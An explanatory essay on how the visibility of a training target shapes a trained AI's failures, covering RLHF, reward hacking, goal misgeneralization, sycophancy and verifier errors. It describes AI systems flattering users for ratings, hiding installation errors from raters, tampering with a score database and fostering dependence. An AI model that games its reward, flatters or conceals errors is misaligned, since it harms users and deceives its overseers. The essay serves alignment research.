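# How a target's visibility in the training signal shapes the errors of a trained AI

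## Training signals, targets and near misses

AI developers shape a system's behaviour partly through a training signal, the scores, rewards or comparisons used to adjust the system while it trains. The signal is rarely what they care about. A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings wants to serve people well, and it uses ratings because software can record them but not whether someone's life went better. Training can therefore slightly miss the developers' goal and produce a system that behaves well when scored but badly in situations the scoring never covered.

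One hypothesis is that the kind of error a trained AI makes depends on what its developers wanted it to be motivated by. If that target is something the training signal records directly, such as the ratings themselves, a slight miss should produce a system that games the signal. If the signal reflects the target only indirectly, as with people's welfare, a slight miss should instead produce a system that pursues some odd stand-in for welfare that the signal didn't rule out.

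Researchers use what "moves" a system as shorthand in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, used by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization*, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, even if the system doesn't represent the goal internally or desire it. In the stronger sense, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a system chooses what to do by predicting which actions lead to favoured outcomes. The weaker sense is enough to explain how a miss escapes notice in training, but the stronger one matters once a system can invent ways of raising its score that nobody has shown it.

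### One answer, from question to update

An imaginary assistant gives everyday advice and learns from scores given by its users and by paid raters. A woman writes that she plans to leave her job and put her savings into a bakery, and asks what it thinks.

The assistant is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the picks are random, the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the developers generate two. One calls the plan brave and suggests names for the shop. The other calculates that rent would use up her savings in five months and suggests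 a weekend market stall first.

Both answers now need a score. Paying people to grade every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, to predict the grades. The textbook account comes from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: developers first teach a text-predicting model to answer questions, then collect people's preferences between answers, train the reward model on those preferences, and finally use its scores to improve the assistant. A standard way to turn preferences into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

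1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices that raters made.

The imaginary company combines two scores, one that predicts the paid raters' judgement and one that predicts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Say the raters' model gives the frank answer 8 and the flattering answer 7, while the users' model gives them 4 and 9. If the users' score counts for a tenth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 7.2. If it counts for three tenths, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 6.8, even though neither model's scores have changed.

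The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number, and undergoes an adjustment that makes higher-scoring actions more likely. In one of its simplest forms the adjustment to the weights θ is

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x),

where x is the question, y the answer, r the answer's score and b a baseline, often the average score of several answers to the same question. The term ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more probable, and α sets how far to move. With the heavier weighting of users the average is 7.2, so the flattering answer comes out at +0.4 and the frank one at −0.4. The next would-be baker is a little more likely to hear that she is brave. Each change is tiny, and developers repeat the procedure over a great many questions. They usually also restrain the process, for instance with a penalty for drifting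 far from the starting model, because, as Lambert puts it, the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective" and a system can over-optimize it.

Some training signals don't require human opinion. In mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer, and developers feed the result into the same training loop.

In every version, the only information about the answer's merit is a single number, r. The formula has no term for whether the score was high because the advice was accurate or because the baker enjoyed the compliment. The update strengthens whatever in the weights made the answer likely, and quite different things could have done so.

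### Signal, target and purpose

In the example, the training signal is the combined score. The company's purpose, what it ultimately wants from the assistant, is for the woman and people like her to end up better off for having asked. Purpose is the standard for judging harm. If she loses her savings after the conversation, the assistant has done badly, even if she rated the conversation highly.

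In practice, what a training signal rewards sometimes differs from what it is meant to encourage. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to a sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees too readily, with their reactions to a less agreeable one. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher, but the study also found that sycophantic answers can worsen users' judgement. A company that trained on those ratings would be rewarding its model for answers that can harm users.

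OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT‑4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. It released an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, even validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the changes together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The episode does not isolate the thumbs data as the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It does show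 that a developer's measurements can favour a model that works against the developer's purpose.

The developers also choose a target, which is the motivation they want training to produce. For the advice assistant, the obvious choice is concern for users' welfare. That target is abstract because the signal reflects welfare only through a rater's belief about whether the advice was good. The rater forms that belief a few minutes after reading the advice, long before any bakery opens or fails.

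The company could instead want an assistant that tries to earn high scores. This is a visible target because the signal records the target's value directly in each training episode, apart from noise that the assistant cannot influence. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* offers an argument for such a target. It tentatively proposes that developers prepare a relatively benign form of reward-seeking for training to select, out of concern that flawed training may select for bad motivations whatever they do. Reward-seeking means choosing actions according to what the system believes its grader rewards.

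A target that is visible in the training signal differs from the purpose of the training. An assistant that hits such a target exactly will still flatter the baker whenever flattery scores better. If the target is welfare, it is the same as the purpose, but it is hard to train for because the training signal doesn't measure welfare directly.

### Why a near miss can look perfect

A near miss is a motivation that produces almost the same behaviour as the target throughout training but different, possibly very different, behaviour in other situations. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering applies the term, in its dictionary sense of "something that falls just short of success", to AI systems whose values come out almost right. Safety engineers use the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, for an accident that almost happened and hurt nobody, whereas in this hypothesis the developers almost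 succeeded and harm may follow.

Suppose the company wanted the assistant to care about users' welfare, but it learned to aim for every user leaving the conversation with a written plan of next steps. The training questions came from people opening shops, changing careers and moving house, and good advice for them nearly always included a plan. The two motivations therefore led to the same answers and earned the same scores. When a recently widowed man later writes to the assistant late at night, wanting to talk about his wife, it gives him a timetable of next steps.

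A company that wants its assistant to aim for high scores can also miss its target. It might want an assistant that tries to earn good ratings by answering questions, but get one that tries to raise the number stored in the company's database. As long as the assistant can't reach the database, it can raise the number only by answering well, so it behaves like the assistant the company wanted.

Shah and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. Training searches for a setting of the weights that scores well on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on that data but act differently on new data. Which one results depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the weights, and on inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If the two settings have the same training scores, examining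 those scores more carefully cannot distinguish them.

A near miss can survive even when the training data contain evidence against it. Shah and colleagues built a small grid-based game in which an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Picking up a shield earned no points but protected the agent and destroyed any monster that ran into it. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful, and then tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, and did so more than an agent trained on the long episodes. It had received points for apples and never for shields, so its experience contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But a preference for shields lowered the score so little over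 25 steps that training did not remove it. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did remove it. The experiment shows that a training signal can be correct at every step and still fail to remove the wrong goal, but a toy game cannot establish how often this happens in a large language model.

The same point holds for motivations more worrying than a taste for shields. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting what motivations training produces, compares three systems: one that wants reward for its own sake, one that seeks reward to gain long-term power, and one driven by a jumble of habits that happened to be rewarded in training. In the essay's idealized picture, all three behave identically during training because each does whatever the process most favours. They behave differently in deployment,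 where they have new options.

### Three established terms, and the hypothesis

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure a target. For example, exam results become a poorer guide to learning when schools teach to the exam.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded according to the height of the red block's underside, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

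Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can happen even when every training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and trained beside an expert that always knew the order. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties.

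According to the hypothesis, these failures depend on the developers' choice of target. If the target is visible in the training signal, a near miss tends to produce signal-gaming, which means raising the signal in ways that do not serve the purpose. If the target is abstract, a near miss tends to produce an idiosyncratic proxy, a goal that agreed with the target on the training data and differs from it in ways the signal never penalised. The database-minded assistant is an example of signal-gaming, and the assistant that hands a timetable to a widower is an example of an idiosyncratic proxy.

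No single work appears to have made the claim in this form, and it is best read as a combination of related arguments. Ngo and colleagues come closest, listing three reasons why a misaligned goal might go along with high reward: the rewards may contain consistent mistakes, the system may fixate on the mechanism that delivers reward, or some feature of the environment may happen to correlate with reward. The first two resemble signal-gaming and the third resembles an idiosyncratic proxy. But they sort goals by what the goals correlate with rather than by what the developers wanted, and one of their examples complicates a neat division. Raters who reward answers on the basis of false beliefs may teach a system to be as convincing as possible, even when its developers wanted honesty, which is an abstract target.

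*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* draws a different two-way split, based on how much training reshapes the desires of a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. If reward keeps reshaping those desires, they come to fit the reward function too closely, including its errors, and the system games it. If developers stop the reshaping early, the desires depend on what the system happened to encounter first and may generalize badly to new situations. On this account, the same target could lead to either failure, depending on when developers stop.

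If the hypothesis is right, the choice of target partly determines how the system will fail. This would matter because, as Redwood Research argues, some misaligned motivations are much more dangerous than others, and developers should plausibly try to control which kind they get. Developers would also know better where to look for failures. A company that trained its assistant to want high scores should monitor the scoring itself and check whether the assistant has found ways to influence the raters or gain access to the database. If the company had trained for welfare instead, those checks could find nothing wrong, and it would do better to test the assistant on people unlike any in the training data, such as the widower.

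## What makes a target visible to the training signal

Take a single training episode e, such as one exchange between the advice assistant and a user. Let T(e) be how well the episode went by the standard of some target T, and let S(e) be the number that training uses to adjust the system. The target is visible if

S(e) = T(e) + ε,

where ε is noise that nothing the system does can influence. A logging fault that garbles one rating in a hundred at random is noise of this kind. A fault that garbles ratings only after very long answers is not, because the assistant controls how long its answers are.

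The target is abstract if S(e) depends on T(e) only through what a judge observes and concludes. The judge is usually a person, but it can also be a reward model or a set of software tests, in which case the conclusion is the verdict the program computes.

When a user gives the assistant's answer four stars, that four goes directly into the update. When the target is the user's welfare, the score depends on a rater's belief about the advice, so it tracks how things actually turn out for the would-be baker only as far as the rater can tell good advice from bad by reading it.

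Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the longer chain a mathematical form. An agent passes through a sequence of states s, which has a true value G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about which sequences s′ might have produced it. The rater then compares episodes by their average value under that belief:

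G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all s′.

Ordinary training on the rater's choices maximizes G_obs instead of G. The two coincide if the rater sees everything and believes what is there.

In one example, an agent must install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips, and can suppress error messages. A rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried it. If the rater seldom suspects concealment, the best-scoring policy is to hide the errors. In simulations, the trained agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

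*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives several reasons a rater's score may not reflect the target. The rater may not see the whole episode, may lack the skill to assess it (as with a difficult proof), or may lack full access to their own values and so be unable to turn them into a number. The paper cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only hovering in front of the ball.

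### Nine targets, from most to least visible

How visible a target is depends on the training signal. Passing tests is a visible target for a company that trains a coding assistant on test results, but an abstract one for a company that trains on users' impressions of the code. The table pairs each of nine targets with the most direct signal a company could realistically collect. The lower rows are only roughly ordered.

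| Target | Most direct signal | What lies between them |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rating | The rating | Random noise |
| Tests passed | The test results | Random noise |
| User retention | A log of who comes back | A delay of weeks |
| Instruction-following | Automatic checks for some instructions, a rater for others | Nothing for a word limit, a judgement for "be gentle" |
| A rater's approval at that moment | The rating | Whether the rater has an opinion and reports it |
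| Approval after reflection | A second rating, weeks later | The same, plus whatever the rater has or hasn't learned since |
| Intent | The user's rating | Whether users know what they wanted and recognize it |
| Honesty | A rater's fact-check | The system's internal workings, which the rater can't see |
| Welfare | A rater's forecast or a follow-up survey | Most of the consequences |

Even the targets in the top rows may be visible only as predictions. In the running example, the scores come from reward models that predict people's ratings, so the visible target is the predicted rating rather than the rating a real user would have given. The two differ systematically because a reward model's mistakes depend on how the assistant words its answers. Retention has a similar problem. A log can show whether someone returns within a month, but a company that can't wait that long will train on a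 prediction instead.

A visible target is not necessarily a good one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It describes a small group of users who consulted Claude compulsively, some over hundreds of exchanges, and asked it whether to shower or eat first. A retention log records these users' return in the same way as that of satisfied customers.

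Honesty is lower in the table than one might expect because a rater can often check whether a statement is true, but honesty depends on whether the statement matches what the system internally represents as true. A fact-check therefore penalizes a system for an honest mistake, in which it states a falsehood that it represents as true, and rewards it for a lie that happens to be true, in which it states something that it represents as false.

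### A rating and the approval behind it

"Approval" can mean an event, such as a person entering a score of 85, or an attitude, such as the person thinking well of the answer. Only the event is fully visible to the training signal, and people can produce it without having the attitude.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange three times. The user had written "Hello" and the AI had offered to help. The annotator gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. These numbers are a perfect record of what the annotator entered, but they are close to worthless as measurements of what the annotator thought of the greeting, probably because the annotator had no opinion of it. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding an opinion.

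That case is extreme, but inconsistent ratings are common. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, annotators scored very similar exchanges at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs. In 44 of these inconsistent pairs, the exchanges were identical. The researchers themselves classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. Those shares describe only the inconsistent ratings. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so ratings reflect approval more closely in easy comparisons than in contested ones.

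The second dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that the errors aren't random, so a company may not be able to average them away and treat approval as visible. Its annotators rated how harmful various requests were, and those who rated less consistently also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. One annotator scored two requests for the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, apparently because of the wording. These people were judging requests, not an AI's answers, but if raters of answers are as sensitive to phrasing, an assistant can influence their errors through its choice of words. Inattention would be a simpler explanation, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

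Approval can also change with time. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to flag interactions that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. Elsewhere in the data, users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and some said "it wasn't me". The study doesn't follow individuals from a thumbs-up to a regret, so it can't show how often approval turns into regret.

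If a company asked users for a second rating later, that would help with messages they had come to regret. It would help less with users who had adopted false beliefs that the assistant endorsed and then acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of those users still held the beliefs, so they might have approved on reflection too. Approval after reflection is therefore a different target from welfare.

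### Contrast cases

Visibility matters most when two goals disagree. Suppose that in some episode the target favours action a, while a rival goal favours action a′. If the target is visible, the noise is the same for both actions and cancels on average, which leaves

average S(a) − average S(a′) = T(a) − T(a′).

When the score measures the target directly, a rival's action that is worse by the target's standard scores worse by exactly that much. With an abstract target, the difference in scores depends on the judge's conclusions about the two actions, so it can be zero or have the wrong sign even when the rival's action is worse.

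A contrast case is a training episode in which two candidate goals favour different actions and the signal scores those actions differently. Contrast cases allow training to distinguish a target from rival goals. An episode is not a contrast case if both goals favour the same action, or if they favour different actions that the signal scores equally.

Two goals may lead to the same answers in training. The assistant that aims for written plans got through training because plans suited nearly everyone it talked to there. If the developers add the widower's message to the training questions, and raters give a patient conversation 8 and a timetable 3, then concern for welfare and fondness for plans will receive different scores. For that difference to affect training, the assistant must still sometimes give both kinds of answer, because an update can reward only answers the assistant has given.

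The goals may also lead to different answers that get the same score. Suppose the would-be baker asks what a shop in her town would cost. An assistant whose goal is to help her looks up local rents, while one whose goal is to sound convincing may invent a plausible figure. A rater who doesn't know the town gives both answers an 8. If the company gives the rater a page of rent listings, the rater can check the figures, and the same question becomes a contrast case.

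Contrast cases can also favour the wrong goal. When users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings made up 30% of the assistant's score, flattery scored higher than frankness, so each such episode trained the assistant to flatter. The size of the score gap also matters. The shield habit in Shah and colleagues' game survived because it lowered the agent's score so little. A fair measure of how well a signal separates a target from a particular rival would therefore include the number of contrast cases, the size of their score gaps and which goal they favour.

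If a target is visible, the training signal scores contrast cases correctly, but the training data may not contain any. As long as the assistant can't reach the company's database, for example, no episode separates wanting to earn good ratings from wanting to raise the number stored there.

Lang and colleagues work out what remains undecided even with unlimited data. They call a candidate value function feedback-compatible if a rater who held it would make exactly the same choices, with the same probabilities, as the real rater. Every feedback-compatible function has the form

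G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to a set they call the ambiguity, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The first part, ker **B**, contains the changes in value that cancel out in the rater's expectations whatever the rater observes. The second, im **Γ**, contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. If the two share only zero, the choices reveal the rater's values up to a constant, which makes no difference to the best policy.

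In the CUDA example, the ambiguity is not zero because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a learning system could place an enormous value on succeeding with errors suppressed and still fit every choice. In a companion example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the ambiguity is zero even though the rater still sees only a log. Feedback can therefore sometimes determine an abstract target completely, but the learning system must know how the rater forms beliefs from what they observe. Small errors in that knowledge do little damage when the ambiguity is zero, but nobody has a description of how real raters form their beliefs.

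Developers increasingly use language models as judges, but these judges often miss the differences that would make a contrast case. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They then made small edits to the claims, and human annotators determined which edits changed the right answer. The judges changed their verdict for only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer, though they kept it for 94.5% of the edits that didn't. They were better at detecting that a claim had become broader ("all basins" instead of "this basin") than that it had become more certain. The test covers one narrow kind of judgement, but a model trained on scores from such judges would often go unpenalized for overstating its confidence.

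### Simple, checkable or known to the system

Visibility is different from simplicity. Whether CUDA is installed is a simple fact, but it is an abstract target for a signal that comes from someone reading a log. The advice assistant's combined score is fully visible, even though it is a complicated function of text, computed by two neural networks and a weighting that somebody chose. Whether language models already have a concept of human values before this training begins is a separate question, because it concerns the system rather than the signal.

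Visibility also differs from automatic checkability. Software can establish that a program passes its tests, but a program that works is still an abstract target, because the tests check only some of the program's behavior. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) trains a detector on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded agent runs with separate labels for whether a run earned a reward and whether it did so through an exploit. A thumbs-up is visible even though a human has to give it.

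A target's visibility also doesn't depend on whether the system knows how its developers score it. Lang and colleagues produced their error-hiding agent by fitting a reward function to a simulated rater's choices and computing the actions that maximized it. The agent hid errors even though it had no model of a rater and no concept of being watched. Conversely, giving an assistant the complete handbook for raters wouldn't make welfare any more visible, because it wouldn't change how welfare affects the score.

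### Measuring too little and measuring something extra

Psychologists have long used scores as evidence of things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Their central question is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which they call construct validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, a four-star rating accurately records that someone gave four stars, but it may be poor evidence that the advice helped.

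Messick names two threats to validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also depend on things the test isn't meant to measure. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose penalizes poor readers who know their history. When a reading test uses a famous passage, some pupils score well because they have read it before, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness."

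The assistant's ratings have both faults. They measure too little of welfare because the rater never learns what happened to the bakery, and they measure something extra because compliments raise them. Measuring too little means that in some episodes a better and a worse action earn the same score. Measuring something extra creates score differences unrelated to the target, which a system can learn to pursue.

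Some of this damage occurs before rating begins, when developers turn an abstract aim into instructions. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares how different projects did this. Some wrote detailed guidelines. Researchers at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and a Stanford dataset used Reddit upvotes as a measure of helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could be consistent, so asking them to rate the same answers twice would not reveal the difference.

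Recent studies of AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, suggest how common these faults are. Benchmarks are not usually training signals, but they also put a number on an abstract quality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that a benchmark should measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, so they also tested formatting.

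*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models, to check whether tests of the same concept give similar rankings. Tests of the same safety concept often didn't. Some of the tests may be bad, or their makers may have defined a concept such as bias in different but equally reasonable ways. The second explanation is less convincing for BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, because its accuracy score ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. A developer who trained a model to raise that score might improve its reasoning and wrongly conclude that it had become fairer.

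An extra ingredient in the training signal is noise only if the system's behaviour doesn't affect it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI judge meant to count false statements by a team of AI agents. The judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had got something wrong. The judge made this mistake more often under one experimental condition than another, which biased the comparison instead of just adding random error. Three capable judges scored in the same way reproduced the problem. If developers used such a judge to train the agents, an agent would score higher by keeping quiet about a teammate's mistakes.

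## Signal-gaming and idiosyncratic proxies told apart

Signal-gaming and the pursuit of an idiosyncratic proxy can look the same from the outside, because in both cases a system that scored well in training later does something its developers didn't want. One system can have both faults, and fixing one can expose the other.

### Three features of an action

Give every action of the advice assistant three features. Benefit, x1, is how much the action helps with the question at hand. Polish, x2, is how impressive it looks. Independence, x3, is positive if the user becomes better at making such decisions herself and negative if she comes to rely on the assistant for them. Raters reward polish as much as benefit and never see independence, so the signal S and the user's welfare W are

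S = x1 + x2

W = x1 + 2·x3.

Training consists of single exchanges with strangers, which are too short to change anyone's independence, so x3 is 0 in every training episode.

Suppose the assistant's goal is a weighted sum of the three features, and training adjusts the weights until the goal matches the scores. That fixes the weights on benefit and polish at 1 each. The weight on independence, c, is always multiplied by zero, so any value of c fits the scores equally well. The learned goal is therefore

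x1 + x2 + c·x3,

and inductive bias sets c. In the simplest training procedure the adjustment to c is proportional to x3, so c never moves from its random starting value. If the developers add a standard penalty on large weights, c shrinks towards zero.

After the assistant's release, the would-be baker opens her shop and consults it every week for a year. The assistant can now affect her independence, and it has three options.

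| Action | (x1, x2, x3) | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: teach her to forecast her own cash flow | (3, 0, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| B: write a handsome report with little in it | (1, 4, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| C: take over the accounts and urge her to bring it every decision | (3, 1, −3) | 4 | −3 |

When c = 0, the assistant ranks the actions exactly as the raters would score them, so it picks B. This is signal-gaming, because B earns the highest score but helps the baker a fifth as much as A would have.

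The company then teaches its raters to ignore polish. The signal becomes S = x1 and the learned goal becomes x1 + c·x3. B is now worth 1 to the assistant, so the assistant won't choose it. If c = −1, A is worth 2 and C is worth 6, and the assistant makes the baker dependent on it. If c = 2, A is worth 5 and C is worth −3, and the assistant teaches her to manage alone. These two assistants would have earned identical scores throughout training.

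Working through every value of c shows what the better raters achieve:

| Value of c | Choice with the original raters | Choice with the improved raters |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1/3 | C | C |
| Between −1/3 and 0 | B | C |
| Between 0 and 2 | B | A |
| Above 2 | A | A |

Once the raters ignore polish, the outcome depends on the sign of c. If c is slightly negative, the improvement in rating lowers welfare from 1 to −3, because the assistant's weight on polish had been outweighing its small negative weight on independence. The exact thresholds come from the numbers in the example, and a real network has no single adjustable weight for independence. But any feature that never varies in training is left unconstrained in the same way.

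### What a perfect rater would find

Suppose the company had every training episode rescored by raters who knew how each one had turned out. They would mark down the answers that had scored well because they were polished, which would reveal the preference for polish. But they would learn nothing about c, because no training episode affected anyone's independence.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between the established terms in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They write that reward hacking is visible in the training distribution, whereas goal misgeneralization appears only when conditions change in deployment.

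The ordinary training record isn't enough to show whether a model is being rewarded for wrong responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each response, and assumes that it accepts every correct response and may also accept some wrong ones. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so training runs the same way in both cases. Even a complete log of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients has the same probability distribution in both, so no monitor that uses only this log can tell the two cases apart.

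The same ambiguity limits repairs. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based on the log alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct responses, because the log would be the same if the right and wrong responses were swapped. An audit that establishes whether particular accepted responses are correct supplies the missing information, as does any judge with outside knowledge. Meek and colleagues, for instance, labelled hacking in their transcripts with an AI judge they had calibrated against human annotations.

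An audit can therefore expose a taste for polish, but to learn about c the company needs episodes of a kind it never ran.

The assistant that wanted to raise the number in the company's database complicates this test. Perfect raters would find nothing wrong with its training answers, so its goal also fits the definition of an idiosyncratic proxy. It still belongs under signal-gaming because it raises the signal once it can reach the database. The definitions overlap whenever a new way of raising the score appears only after training.

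### A miss relative to what?

An assistant that flatters people for ratings has hit the target "high ratings", so it seems odd to call its behaviour the result of a near miss. The oddity remains unless we specify what the assistant missed, because there are several possibilities.

One possible target is considered approval, meaning ratings that users would stand by after thinking them over. The company may have wanted this rather than raw ratings, in which case the flatterer has missed its target. But considered approval is abstract, so the standard case of signal-gaming would then be a near miss of an abstract target, and it would count against the hypothesis.

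Alternatively, the company did want an assistant that seeks high ratings, and it got one. Training worked, but the company chose a target that didn't match its purpose, and that mismatch causes the harm.

"Miss" could also mean failing to serve the purpose, which here is welfare. In that sense the flatterer misses, but so do the assistant that hands a timetable to a widower and nearly every other possible flawed assistant. On this reading, the developers' choice of target plays no part in the hypothesis.

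The hypothesis is informative only if the target determines whether training missed and the purpose determines whether the result is harmful. For visible targets, it then predicts that harmful behaviour will mostly be behaviour that raises the signal, whether training hits the target exactly or narrowly misses it. This is almost true by definition for exact hits, but it could be false for near misses. A company would have a counterexample if it aimed for a rating-seeker and got an assistant obsessed with written plans, or if it aimed for concern with welfare and got a rating-seeker. Developers must also name the target before they see the results, because otherwise anyone can defend the hypothesis by revising what the developers "really" wanted.

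The three-feature example doesn't settle the question, because its arithmetic doesn't include the company's target. The learned goal is x1 + x2 + c·x3 whether the company wanted a score-seeker or a friend. Suppose the target was the original score S, which is visible in the training signal, and training narrowly missed it, giving c = −1. The learned goal is then an idiosyncratic proxy, because the assistant values C at 7 and B at 5 and so picks C even though B would score higher.

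So the hypothesis holds only if aiming at a visible target changes training or how the system generalizes. This could happen if the assistant learned the concept of a score and applied it in new situations. It would then work out how the raters would judge each action and behave as if c were 0. Whether training tends to produce that concept is an empirical question that the algebra can't settle.

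Another baseline determines how bad an outcome must be to count as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a test for whether the proxy was reasonable and a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the assistant before this round of training. It is hackable if optimizing it yields less true reward than the reference policy did. If the earlier assistant gave the baker a welfare of 2, then an assistant that picks B, with a welfare of 1, is hacking. If the earlier assistant gave her 0, the same choice is disappointing but does not count as hacking.

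*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two other reference points. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is detrimental. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and is typically far lower. A robot that knocks over a vase produces an outcome below baseline but nowhere near catastrophic. If the baker's welfare without any assistant would have been 0, B still helps her a little and C harms her. That ranking depends on the numbers in this example, and with others a gamed signal could easily do more damage than an odd proxy.

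### When a proxy is hackable

The standard formal account of gaming comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually discounted. Two reward functions, with values J1 and J2, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

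J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

Switching from one policy to the other can look better by one standard but be worse by the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, a set of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner, so leaving out the kitchen is harmless.

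The proxy stops being harmless if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5 scores 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner. So whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available. The same is true of the advice assistant. With the improved raters, signal and welfare both equal x1 on every training episode. Once option C is available, it scores 3 on the signal and −3 on welfare, while B scores 1 on both.

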